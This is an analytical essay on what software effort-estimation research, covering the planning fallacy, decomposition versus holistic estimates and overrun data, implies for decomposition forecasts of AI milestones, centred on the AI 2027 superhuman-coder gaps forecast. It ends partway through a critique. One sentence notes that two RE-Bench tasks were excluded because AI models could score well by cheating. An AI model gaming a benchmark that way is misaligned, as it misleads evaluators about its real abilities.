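# What the software effort estimation record teaches about decomposition forecasts of AI milestones

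## Four ways to forecast when something will be finished

Software effort estimation means predicting, before a project starts, how much work it will take. Companies use these predictions to set prices and promise delivery dates, and researchers have spent decades comparing them with the work the projects actually took. AI forecasters, whose field is younger, try to predict when milestones will be reached, such as the first AI system that can do a professional programmer's whole job. Both groups use much the same methods to predict when something will be finished.

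In a decomposition forecast, the forecaster splits the task or milestone into parts, estimates each part and combines the results. Project planners call this bottom-up estimation, as opposed to a top-down or holistic estimate of the whole task. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series to the date when it reaches a threshold. A throughput forecast divides the remaining work by the amount finished per unit of time. A reference-class forecast is based on the outcomes of finished cases similar enough to the new one.

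### One release, three answers

Suppose a team has to deliver a new version of a billing program. The lead engineer splits the work into four parts and estimates 8 weeks for rebuilding the database, 12 for the payment module, 6 for the customer screens and 4 for testing. The team will do them one after another, so the decomposition forecast is 30 weeks.

A colleague looks at the team's task list instead. It holds 40 items of roughly equal size, and the team has lately finished one a week, so the colleague forecasts 40 weeks. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, a review of research on how people predict how long work takes, recommend this throughput calculation when a team has no relevant history. The team starts the work, measures its pace and extrapolates. They think few prediction models do better, because the data come from the work being forecast. The forecast depends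 on the list staying the same length. If the client adds ten items, it becomes 50 weeks.

Someone else finds from the company's records that past releases took, on average, 1.3 times as long as estimated. Applying that ratio to the lead's 30 weeks gives 39 weeks. The ratio can still be useful even if the records cover very different products. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, pointed out that development projects in different technologies are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by absolute cost. A project's cost depends on features specific to that project, while its overrun depends on how realistically people plan, which varies less from product to product.

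The 39 and the 40 are close only because of the numbers chosen for the example, but both exceed 30 for a more general reason. The team's measured pace and the durations of past releases already include the sick days, rework and meetings that the lead did not list. An estimator who adds up parts has to think of these things and estimate them.

### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation suits a quantity that people have measured repeatedly. If an index of some AI ability stands at 50 and rises 10 points a year, the forecaster extrapolates that it will reach 90 in four years.

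Like the throughput forecast, this one divides the amount remaining by the rate of progress. But the 40 items on the task list more or less make up the release, whereas an index score of 90 is only a proxy for the ability whose arrival the forecaster wants to predict. Someone has to justify placing the milestone at 90 rather than 100, and that choice alone shifts the forecast by a year.

Many AI series grow by a constant factor each year instead of a constant amount. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, report that the computation used to train leading AI models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. For a series like this the forecaster divides logarithms:

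years to threshold = log(threshold ÷ current level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A thousandfold increase takes 5.0 years at fourfold annual growth and 3.9 years at sixfold annual growth. Such calculations assume the trend will continue. As Sarma and colleagues note, extending a trend cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and it is often unclear how the measured quantity relates to general intelligence.

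### Effort and duration

Effort is the hours of work a task takes, and duration is the calendar time until it is done. Software estimates usually concern effort, since hours determine the cost, while an AI forecast concerns a date. A finding about one does not automatically apply to the other.

If the work divided perfectly, a 1,200-hour job would take one engineer 30 forty-hour weeks and three engineers 10. It rarely does, because people who work together also have to coordinate. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which teams built a Lego model. Two-person teams averaged 36 minutes of total work, and four-person teams averaged 53. If everyone was busy throughout, the elapsed time was 18 minutes for the two-person teams and about 13 for the four-person teams. Doubling the team raised the effort by almost half and shortened the duration by about a quarter.

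Effort and duration can therefore move in opposite directions. A client who insists on an early delivery date may get it, but with a bigger team and more total hours. For an AI milestone, even a perfect estimate of the remaining research effort would not be enough to forecast a date. The forecaster would also need to know how many researchers will work on the problem, how much computing power they will have, and how much AI systems will speed up their work.

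### The planning fallacy and anchoring

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own plan to finish sooner than similar plans have finished. The term comes from a 1977 report that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. They observed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after repeatedly missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but Kahneman and Tversky argued that it could not explain all of it, because people often underestimate even when they are penalized for doing so.

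Kahneman and Tversky blamed the kind of information that planners attend to. They distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, such as the particular building, crew and site, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. Planners mostly take what they called an internal approach, working from the constituents of the specific problem and neglecting the distribution. Their example was a building that will open on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or unusual weather. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be substantial, and people are bad at judging this intuitively. With ten independent disturbances at 5% each, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

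Their remedy, the external approach, was to ask how long such projects usually take instead of imagining how the plan might fail. Reference-class forecasting applies this approach. Decomposition works against it because listing components draws attention to the specifics of the case.

Kahneman and Tversky doubted that people add enough slack to their plans. Their reason was anchoring, the pull that a previously seen number or wording has on a later estimate. The lead engineer who suspects that 30 weeks is optimistic may move to 33 and feel prudent, even though the company's own records point to 39. A client can also set the anchor by mentioning a budget before anyone has made an estimate.

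The planning fallacy does not show up everywhere. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general tendency towards optimism across the studies they reviewed, and people often overestimated small tasks. They did find optimism in software projects of at least 100 hours, where the median overrun was about 20%.

### Three ways of combining parts

AI forecasters combine their parts in different ways, and the arithmetic affects what can go wrong.

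**Adding times.** The usual procedure in software is to estimate the time for each part and add up the estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen give the example of a project whose four components need 100, 400, 50 and 50 hours, with administration at 20% of the rest. The total is 600 hours plus 120, or 720. The sum is too low if the estimator supplies the most likely time for each part, because only means add up correctly. A task planned for 30 hours can overrun by 270 hours but can't finish more than 30 hours early, so the distribution of possible times has a long tail on the late side and the mean lies above the most likely value. In another of their examples, a drive to work most often takes 30 minutes but averages 40. Adding up the most likely times for 200 trips gives 6,000 minutes, while the realistic total is around 8,000. If the 8, 12, 6 and 4 weeks in the billing release were most likely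 times, then the 30-week total was too low from the start, even if the lead forgot nothing.

The same tail affects anyone who forecasts from past projects. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study of 4,000 software projects in which the median overrun was around zero but the mean was 107%, because a minority of projects ran far over their estimates.

**Multiplying probabilities.** The forecaster lists the advances a milestone requires, estimates the probability that each arrives by a certain year, and multiplies these to get the probability that the milestone arrives by then. Five advances at 80% each give 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Multiplying is valid only if the advances are independent, or if each probability is conditional on the earlier advances having succeeded. If one discovery would deliver all five, the right answer is 80%. Adding a sixth requirement at 80% lowers the product to 26%, even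 if it is one of the first five under another name.

**Multiplying growth rates** means splitting a trend into its causes and combining their rates. Forecasters often do this with effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. Suppose that each year spending on training doubles, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, and algorithms become twice as efficient. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year (2 × 1.5 × 2), and the forecaster extends that rate to a threshold. Errors compound with time. If spending grows by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the yearly rate falls to 4.5, and after four years the total increase is about 410-fold instead of about 1,300-fold.

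In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong use "decomposition" only for multiplicative problems, which they describe as its traditional meaning, and call an additive breakdown disaggregation or segmentation. Software researchers use "decomposition" for both. MacGregor and Armstrong expect splitting a problem to help when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts have smaller relative errors than the whole, and the errors are not all in the same direction. An estimator who is too optimistic about every part gains nothing from having many parts. These conditions are hard to check in advance, and MacGregor and Armstrong concede that they are difficult to state in operational terms.

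### Why software is a useful comparison

The software record contains many estimates that people wrote down beforehand for projects that were then finished. AI forecasting mostly lacks such a record. In one project that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, the estimates for 443 tasks came to 2,723 hours and the work took 3,130. Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* gathered fifteen studies that compared expert judgement with formal estimation models. They included observations of 140 changes to one industrial system and of 145 maintenance tasks at another organisation. Five studies favoured the experts, five the models, and five found no difference.

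The software evidence is also largely about human judgement, which makes it more relevant to AI forecasts than evidence about formulas would be. Jørgensen found no survey in which most estimates came from formal models. At one large telecom company, 84% of project estimates were based on expert judgement. A forecaster who assigns a probability to a missing AI advance does something similar with far less feedback. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts, those whose outcomes are now known, among the field's main weaknesses.

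The comparison is limited because AI milestones are defined much more loosely than software projects. A software project has a specification that, even if it is vague and clients change it, gives the team a rough idea of what to build and when to stop. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two milestones that sound similar.

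A milestone may also need something that nobody has invented. Some researchers expect larger versions of current AI systems to reach human-level ability across most work, while others think new kinds of algorithm will have to come first. The lead engineer can estimate 12 weeks for a payment module because programmers have built many of them. An estimate for a missing algorithm is more like Kahneman and Tversky's example of a forecast with little or no relevant past data, the date at which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia.

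## What software experiments found about estimating in parts

### How far software projects overrun

Software projects usually need more work than their estimators predict, though the best-known figure probably exaggerates the problem. *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects* (Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen, 2004) reviewed ten industry surveys from 1984 to 2002. Between 60% and 80% of projects overran their estimated effort or schedule, and the average overrun was 30–40%. The best-known figure, an average overrun of 89%, comes from a 1994 report by the Standish Group, a consultancy. The group refused to tell the reviewers how it had chosen its sample, calling this a business secret. Its questionnaire also seems to have had no option for projects that finished ahead of plan, so they would have counted as overruns of less than 20%.

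None of the other surveys used a random sample, and nearly all relied on mailed questionnaires in which people described their own projects. Moløkken-Østvold and colleagues instead interviewed managers in Norway and found similar overruns. Across 42 projects, the work ran over the estimate by an average of 41%, with averages of 67% for public clients and 21% for private ones. One reason they suggest for the difference is that public clients tend to pick the lowest bid, which often comes from the least experienced bidder.

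A much larger dataset shows a different result for the typical project. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers the budgets and final costs of 4,677 IT projects from companies and US government agencies. The median project's cost matched its budget but, as with the 4,000 projects that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite, the mean was far higher than the median, at 1.8 times the budget. In a later clarification, Flyvbjerg and colleagues reported that 1,870 projects (40%) went over budget and 495 (11%) more than doubled it. In the worst case, a small workflow project with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000.

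Among the projects that more than doubled their budgets, the overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. With the exponent that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted, about 40% of these projects at least quadruple their budgets. The variance of this distribution is undefined, so a company cannot work out a safe margin from the spread of its past overruns. The true overruns may be worse, because only 29 of the 367 companies that the researchers approached agreed to share data, and the dataset leaves out cancelled projects.

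Projects can also overrun on cost and schedule separately. Budzier and Flyvbjerg studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects in *Overspend?* (2013) and found that the typical one had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than expected. The worst projects overran more on cost than on time. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that one in six projects had overruns averaging 200% on cost and almost 70% on schedule.

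Single tasks are also hard to estimate, even when they last only a few hours. According to Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), a blog post summarising the available datasets, about 30% of task estimates are accurate, 68% are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four. Developers do not become more accurate with practice.

### Estimating the same project both ways

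Overrun figures can't show whether estimating in parts causes overruns, because the estimators used many different methods. A better test is to have people estimate the same work both in parts and as a whole, but few researchers have done this with software.

For *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004), Jørgensen paid a large Norwegian consultancy for the time of seven estimation teams, each with a project manager and one or two developers. The teams estimated two real projects that others at the company had finished or nearly finished, and that no participant knew about. Project A took 1,340 hours and project B took 766. Four teams estimated A in parts and B as a whole, and the other three did the reverse.

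The teams had about 90 minutes for the bottom-up estimates and used the company's standard list of nine activities, such as design, programming and testing. They had about 60 minutes for the holistic estimates, and Jørgensen told them to compare the project with earlier ones without breaking it into activities. The relative error is the gap between the estimate and the actual hours, divided by the actual hours.

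| Project | Method | Estimates (hours) | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1,340 hours) | In parts | 1,054; 1,152; 1,496; 1,920 | 23% |
| A (1,340 hours) | As a whole | 540; 1,500; 2,200 | 45% |
| B (766 hours) | In parts | 760; 1,070; 1,168 | 31% |
| B (766 hours) | As a whole | 860; 960; 1,344; 1,600 | 55% |

Estimating in parts nearly halved the error on both projects. But with three or four estimates in each group, one team can shift an average a lot, and Jørgensen ran no significance tests. Most participants were also used to estimating in parts and had little practice with the holistic method.

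The holistic estimates varied widely in accuracy. Two teams remembered similar projects and how many hours they had taken, and each came within 12% of the actual figure. The other five missed by 67% on average. Two of those five had thought of a similar project but could not remember its hours, and the company's database of past projects was too hard to search to help. Jørgensen concluded that experts need to recall a very similar project to make an accurate holistic estimate, and that they transfer experience poorly from less similar projects.

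Jørgensen points out that the bottom-up method may have looked better here than it would on a project that people tend to underestimate. Ten of the fourteen estimates were too high, perhaps because both projects were smaller than the company's average. When people estimate too high, forgetting an activity brings the total closer to the truth.

The company's own staff had also estimated both projects in parts before the work began, at 1,251 and 824 hours, both within 8% of the actual effort. The teams in the experiment could not question the customer and had less time than usual, which may explain why they did worse.

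Jørgensen filmed the discussions and later studied how the teams reached their estimates. *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation* (2005) reports that about 80% of the talk that led to a number contained no explanation of where it came from. In one exchange, a project leader suggested 40 hours for programming eight user screens, the developer thought each screen would need a day or two, and they settled on 100 hours. That team's bottom-up estimate for the whole project was 760 hours, six hours off the actual effort. Jørgensen also read estimators' descriptions of how they had estimated 52 other projects. Most had estimated in parts, but about 60% of the descriptions didn't explain how the estimators chose the numbers. Splitting a project gives a reviewer a list of activities to check, but the estimate for each activity may still be a guess.

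An experiment in Moløkken-Østvold's thesis had the opposite result. Twenty employees of a Norwegian web-development company estimated the work needed to put a technical encyclopaedia online, each using whatever method they preferred. The ten who estimated it in parts gave a median of 937 hours, and the seven who estimated it as a whole gave a median of 1,260. The project took 2,365 hours, so the medians were 60% and 47% too low.

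This is weak evidence against estimating in parts. If the method made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 44% of the time. The participants also chose their own method, and eight of the ten who estimated in parts were programmers or project managers with a technical background. Technical staff gave lower estimates on average, 830 hours against 1,345 for designers and customer managers. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen suggest that programmers may estimate low partly because it makes them look competent.

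Forgotten work probably lowered some estimates too. Five participants, four of them technical, said afterwards that missing activities were one reason their estimates were lower than other people's. They had worked from a two-page specification, without a common list of activities. Jørgensen's seven teams had specifications of 11 and 14 pages and the company's standard list of activities, so it was probably harder for them to leave something out.

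### Overconfident ranges

When software estimators give a range of possible times, the range tends to be much too narrow. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (Connolly and Dean, 1997) reports two experiments in which advanced programming students gave distributions of how long they would take to complete specific software projects and their subtasks. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of these distributions, compared with the one in fifty or so that would have fallen there if the distributions had been realistic.

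Splitting the work into subtasks did not widen the distributions. Neither did training in estimation, or changes to the wording and order of the questions. Jørgensen reports that estimating in parts improved accuracy in one of the two experiments and made no difference in the other.

Jørgensen's professional teams were overconfident as well. Each gave a minimum and a maximum number of hours and the probability that the actual effort would fall between them. The average stated probability was 86%, but only six of the fourteen ranges (43%) contained the actual effort. The hit rate was the same for both methods. One team was 90% sure that project A would take between 500 and 700 hours, and it took 1,340. The fourteen ranges cover only two projects, so they are not independent tests, but the result agrees with Connolly and Dean's.

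People who thought they knew how to build the system were no better at estimating the effort. In four cases, at least one team member claimed to know very much about how to build it. Relative to the estimates, these teams' ranges were less than half as wide as the others, and only one of the four contained the actual effort, compared with five of the other ten.

Adding up parts can make the range for the total too narrow. Suppose a project has four equal parts and the estimate for each is uncertain by 50%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by only 25%. But if a single cause slows every part, such as an unfamiliar programming tool, the total is still uncertain by 50%. An estimator who assumes the errors are independent will then give a range half as wide as it should be.

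A procedure that encouraged Connolly and Dean's students to set generous upper and lower limits did make their distributions significantly less narrow. Connolly and Dean explain the overconfidence with a model of incomplete search, in which people consider only some of the ways the work could go. On this account, dividing a project into subtasks helps only if it also makes the estimator think of more ways the subtasks could go wrong.

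### Why splitting raises or lowers the total

Psychologists have often found that people overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, so dividing a long task into short ones should raise the total estimate. Forsyth and Burt tested this in 2008 with everyday office work, such as delivering letters, making phone calls and proofreading. In their first experiment, two groups predicted the time for the same six tasks. One group gave a single total for the first three and separate predictions for the last three, and the other group did the opposite. The separate predictions added up to 9% and 10% more than the actual time for the two sets of tasks, while the single totals were 2% and 5% too high.

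In the second experiment, people tended to predict too little time. The single totals were 13% and 26% too low, and the separate predictions were 0% and 8% too low. Splitting raised the predictions in both experiments, which made them less accurate in the first and more accurate in the second. Whether splitting helps therefore depends on whether people would otherwise have predicted too much time or too little.

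The same thing happens when people look back on time they have spent. Roy, Burns and Radzevick, in *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (2019), had 381 people listen to a song and a news report and fill in a questionnaire, then estimate how long each had taken and how long the whole session had lasted. On average, the estimates for the parts added up to too much and the estimate for the whole was too low, even though people gave all these answers one after another. Roy and colleagues suspect that the first answer influences the later ones, so someone who begins by overestimating a short part may then give higher numbers for everything else.

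Records from software companies seem to show the opposite pattern. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2021* (2021) gives a formula that fits many sets of task records:

actual time ≈ K × (estimated time)^0.9

K is a constant that differs between projects. If K is 1.2 and times are in hours, a task estimated at 1 hour takes about 1.2 hours, and one estimated at 10 hours takes about 9.5. Developers would then underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones, and splitting a project into short tasks would lower the total estimate.

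The conflict may come from grouping the tasks in different ways. The formula groups them by estimated time. Tasks with high estimates include many that developers overestimated, so as a group they finish early. If one groups tasks by actual time instead, the long ones include many that ran over, so they look underestimated. According to Shape of Code, the formula often explains about half of the variation in the data. If that holds on a logarithmic scale, using the same data to predict the estimate from the actual time makes the estimate proportional to the actual time to the power of about 0.56 (0.5 ÷ 0.9), so long tasks look underestimated. The office-task experiments avoid this problem because they compare two predictions of the same work, but their tasks were far simpler than software.

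### Forgotten parts and checklists

Forgetting parts makes the total estimate too low. Suppose the lead engineer on the billing release leaves out a quarter of the work. Even if the estimates for the listed parts are perfect and add up to 30 weeks, the release will take 40. To reach 40 from the same list, the lead would have to overestimate every part by a third.

A quarter is not an extreme figure. Jones writes in *Estimating Software Costs* that quality assurance, technical writing and integration together can take more than 25% of a project's effort, and that estimators tend to ignore or underestimate them because they are not separate phases. This is a practitioner's judgement, not an experimental result, but it fits Jørgensen's recordings. When the teams estimated in parts, they spent 16% of their discussion on the effort for programming and 7% on the effort for analysis, design and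 everything else. Some simply set the effort for the other activities as a percentage of the programming effort.

A complete list of parts can still leave out the effect of one part on another. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the largest overruns may come from interdependent components, where a problem in one causes problems in the next. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce substantial overruns. An engineer who estimates the database and the payment module separately may estimate each accurately and still miss the weeks lost when a change to the database breaks the payment module.

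Unpacking deals with forgotten parts more directly. The estimator lists the parts of a task, or reads a list of them, and then estimates the task as a whole. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which people predicted how long they would take to format a document to match a printed version. Their predictions averaged eight and a half minutes without reminders and about 13 minutes with reminders of details such as italics and special characters.

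The same review reports that estimates were 10% too low on average for software projects whose estimators used checklists and 38% too low for projects without them. But this is a comparison between projects, and companies that use checklists may also be better run in other ways. Roy and colleagues note that unpacking lengthened the estimates in most studies but had no effect in others. Reminders are less likely to help when they mention parts that are obvious, small or close to the end of the task.

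A detailed plan can make people more optimistic, especially about when they will finish. Someone who works out when, where and how to do each step may then expect the work to go exactly as imagined. Both a checklist of commonly forgotten activities and a step-by-step schedule break the work down, but the checklist can lengthen a forecast while the schedule can shorten it.

### When splitting helps

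In software experiments that directly compared the two approaches, estimating in parts was more accurate than estimating the whole in Jørgensen's experiment with 17 professionals and in one of Connolly and Dean's two experiments. It made no difference in their other one. It was less accurate in Moløkken-Østvold's experiment with 20 professionals, but that difference could easily be due to chance. These results do not support a general rule against decomposition, and the experiments are too few and too small to support one in favour.

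The evidence suggests that splitting a task should help most when people would otherwise underestimate it and have a reliable list of its parts. Splitting can hurt when they already estimate too high, or when the list has large gaps. Jørgensen advised software companies to estimate in parts unless the estimators have experience of very similar projects or access to records of them.

Neither of Jørgensen's options is easy to apply to an AI milestone, because forecasters have no very similar finished project to recall and no standard list of parts.

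## Adding up gaps in the AI 2027 forecast of superhuman coders

Forecasters can still write their own list of parts, and one group did so for AI that writes software. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described how AI might become superhuman within about two years. Much of the scenario depends on AI taking over the coding at a leading AI company. A supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimated when that would happen.

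AI 2027 forecasts the arrival of a superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing power, an AI company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has human research engineers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI has to carry out experiments but does not have to choose them.

The supplement uses two methods. The first extends the trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The second, called benchmarks and gaps, is a decomposition forecast, with separate estimates from Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch. Lifland gives the second method more weight because it explicitly estimates the remaining obstacles.

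### From a benchmark to a date

The method starts with RE-Bench, seven machine-learning engineering tasks from the AI evaluation group METR, such as making a training program run faster. The starting code for each task scores 0 and a human expert's reference solution scores 1. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the tasks, because AI models could do well on the other two by luck or by cheating. They count the benchmark as saturated when an AI averages 1.5 without costing more than a human. They think the best human could score about 1.5 in eight hours. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6.

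To estimate when an AI would reach 1.5, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0. The curve crossed 1.5 in 2026. Each forecaster then chose a range for the simulation. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch used September 2025 to January 2031.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench could still be far from a superhuman coder. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025) found that the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours the humans were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The tasks also let the AI check its score at any time and require little knowledge of existing code. Engineers at AI companies work on much larger programs, often from vague instructions.

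Lifland and Jurkovic listed these differences as gaps and measured each by the number of months it would take to close if AI kept improving at its 2024 rate. They added up the gaps and converted the total into calendar time, much as a project planner converts effort into duration.

The conversion matters because the forecasters expected AI to speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. The model attributes half of AI progress to algorithms and half to growing computing power. If only algorithms speed up, overall progress becomes (8.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 4.75 times as fast, so a gap that would take 4.75 months to close without the speed-up closes in one month. The model phases in the speed-up as the gaps close. It also assumes that computing power and the research workforce will grow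 more slowly from about 2028 or 2029, and it subtracts up to a few months because companies have better AI systems internally than they release.

### How large the gaps are

The forecasters gave these median sizes, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

| Gap | What the AI has to be able to do | Lifland (80% interval) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Complete month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 | 12.7 |
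| Engineering complexity | Work with more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several connected programs | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run as 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 | 13.5 |
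| Other gaps | Overcome obstacles missing from the list | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The estimate of the time-horizon gap is based on the most data. Lifland expected an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench to complete tasks of two or three hours with 80% reliability, and he put the target at roughly 90 hours, about five doublings away. At his median of three months per doubling, closing the gap would take 15 months, close to the 18 months that the simulation gave.

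Lifland's estimate for feedback loops relies much more on judgement. He guessed that AI would need another 1 to 18 months of progress to succeed without trying many solutions and keeping the best. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work gives even less feedback, and then by 10–50%, because an AI that could manage huge coding projects would already have learned much of what it needed. He asked the AI model o3-mini to combine the ranges, and its answer of 0.8 to 45 months seemed right to him. FutureSearch's median was three times as high. One of its reasons was that AI agents had checked their RE-Bench scores about ten times as often as human experts had.

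The last gap is an allowance for forgotten parts, which few software estimators make so openly. Lifland allows 5.5 months, which adds 15% to the 37 months of gaps he could name, and FutureSearch allows 14.7 months, which adds 25% to its own. Both add less than the third needed to make up for forgetting a quarter of a software project. Nobody has built a superhuman coder, so forecasters can't learn from finished projects which parts they tend to forget, and a larger allowance than in software seems reasonable.

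It is also unclear where the allowances came from. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no reasons for theirs, and FutureSearch's published reasons repeat word for word the ones it gave for the feedback-loops gap. Lifland added a further margin outside the model. His median was December 2028 from the gaps alone, but his overall median, which also reflected factors the model leaves out, was 2030.

### Why the medians do not add up to the total

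The sums in the table are useful for comparing forecasters, but they understate how much progress each one expected to need. The time-horizon gap comes from its own simulation, but Lifland and Jurkovic gave every other gap a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. This gives the possible sizes a long tail on the high side, like that of software overruns.

The median of a lognormal is the geometric mean of the two ends of its 80% interval. For Lifland's feedback-loops gap, that is √(0.8 × 45) = 6 months. The mean is higher:

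σ = ln(45 ÷ 6) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.57

mean = 6 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 21 months

Here σ is the spread of the logarithm, and 1.28 is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to its 90th percentile. The gap is as likely to take less than 6 months as more, but the small chance of a very long delay raises the mean to 21 months. The medians of Lifland's six lognormal gaps add up to 24.5 months, and the means add up to about 68.

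A forecaster who wants the date by which superhuman coders have a 50% chance of arriving needs the median of the total. This is also higher than the sum of the medians, unless the gaps are perfectly correlated. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7 between gaps, which puts the median total for the six at roughly 30 months. They avoided the error of adding medians by running a simulation that draws a size for every gap, adds up the sizes and repeats this many times to produce a distribution for the total.

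The correlation also keeps the range for the total from being too narrow. If AI is slow to learn long tasks, it may well be slow to learn to handle large programs too. The intervals for the separate gaps are also far wider than those most software estimators give. For example, the top of Lifland's range for feedback loops is 56 times the bottom.

Wide intervals can distort the median, however, because lowering the bottom end also lowers the median. In his notes on feedback loops, Jurkovic first estimated a gap of 12 to 24 months. He expected earlier progress to have closed about half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. He then extended the low end because skills learned on easily checked tasks might carry over well. His final interval was 0.5 to 18 months, so his median was 3 months, half the 6-month minimum he had calculated.

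### Closing gaps in sequence or at the same time

AI companies work on several abilities at once, and a single new model may write longer programs, need less feedback and cost less to run. If companies started on all seven gaps at the same time, and each took Lifland's median time to close, the whole job would take as long as the longest gap, 18 months instead of 42.5.

Lifland and Jurkovic defined the gaps to be sequential. Each milestone includes the previous one and adds a difficulty. For example, the feedback-loops milestone requires everything in the engineering-complexity milestone, but without tests or clear instructions. The size of that gap is therefore the extra time needed to reach the milestone after AI can handle large codebases, so the gaps can be added together.

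The sum is right only if the forecasters estimated the extra time each gap adds once the earlier ones are closed. A forecaster who instead estimates the whole time from today's AI to one that works without feedback will count some of the same progress twice. Lifland tried to avoid this. He halved his initial estimate of 6 months for engineering complexity because the AI would have to improve only in that respect. He gave parallel projects 1.4 months because an AI that had passed the earlier milestones would already have most of the skills. But nobody has measured how much these abilities overlap, so the size of each deduction is a guess.

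If one advance closed several gaps, the later ones would add almost no time. The model only partly allows for this. If every one of Lifland's gaps came out at the low end of its 80% interval, the total would still be 6.3 months. The correlation makes the gaps more likely to be small together than if they were independent, but also more likely to be large together, as when one missing ability holds up everything else.

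### Lifland's dates by both methods

Lifland used both methods in April 2025 and revised both in May. His medians and 80% intervals were:

| Method | April 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon trend | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) |

The gaps method gave the later date both times, by 16 months and then by 13. Jurkovic's median was 2027 with either method. FutureSearch used only the gaps method and got 2032.

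The trend method also allows for the gaps. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to complete real work projects that take the best humans six months, but he set the threshold on METR's test tasks at ten years. He raised it mainly because those tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback, and because METR had timed people who were less expert and less familiar with the code. Going from six months to ten years takes 4.3 doublings, which adds about 19 months at his median of 4.5 months per doubling. The trend method handles cost and speed separately, and the medians of the other five lognormal gaps add up to 17.6 months. The two methods therefore make similar allowances for much the same obstacles.

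The two forecasts also share assumptions about how fast time horizons grow and how much AI speeds up research, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The May revision shows how much they depend on these assumptions. Its largest change, better modelling of diminishing returns in software research, moved the trend forecast 13 months later and the gaps forecast 8 months later. The gaps forecast moved by 15 months because Lifland changed how the model turns progress into calendar time, and none of the changes he listed altered his judgement of how large a gap was.

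### titotal's critique and the reply

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the forecast's code and published a long critique. One objection concerned the curve that Lifland and Jurkovic used in case time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Lifland gave this case a probability of 45% and Jurkovic 40%. On this curve each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the doubling times add up to

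4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, no matter how short it was at the start. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date was still 2026. The gaps method depends less on this curve because it uses the curve only up to projects of about a month.

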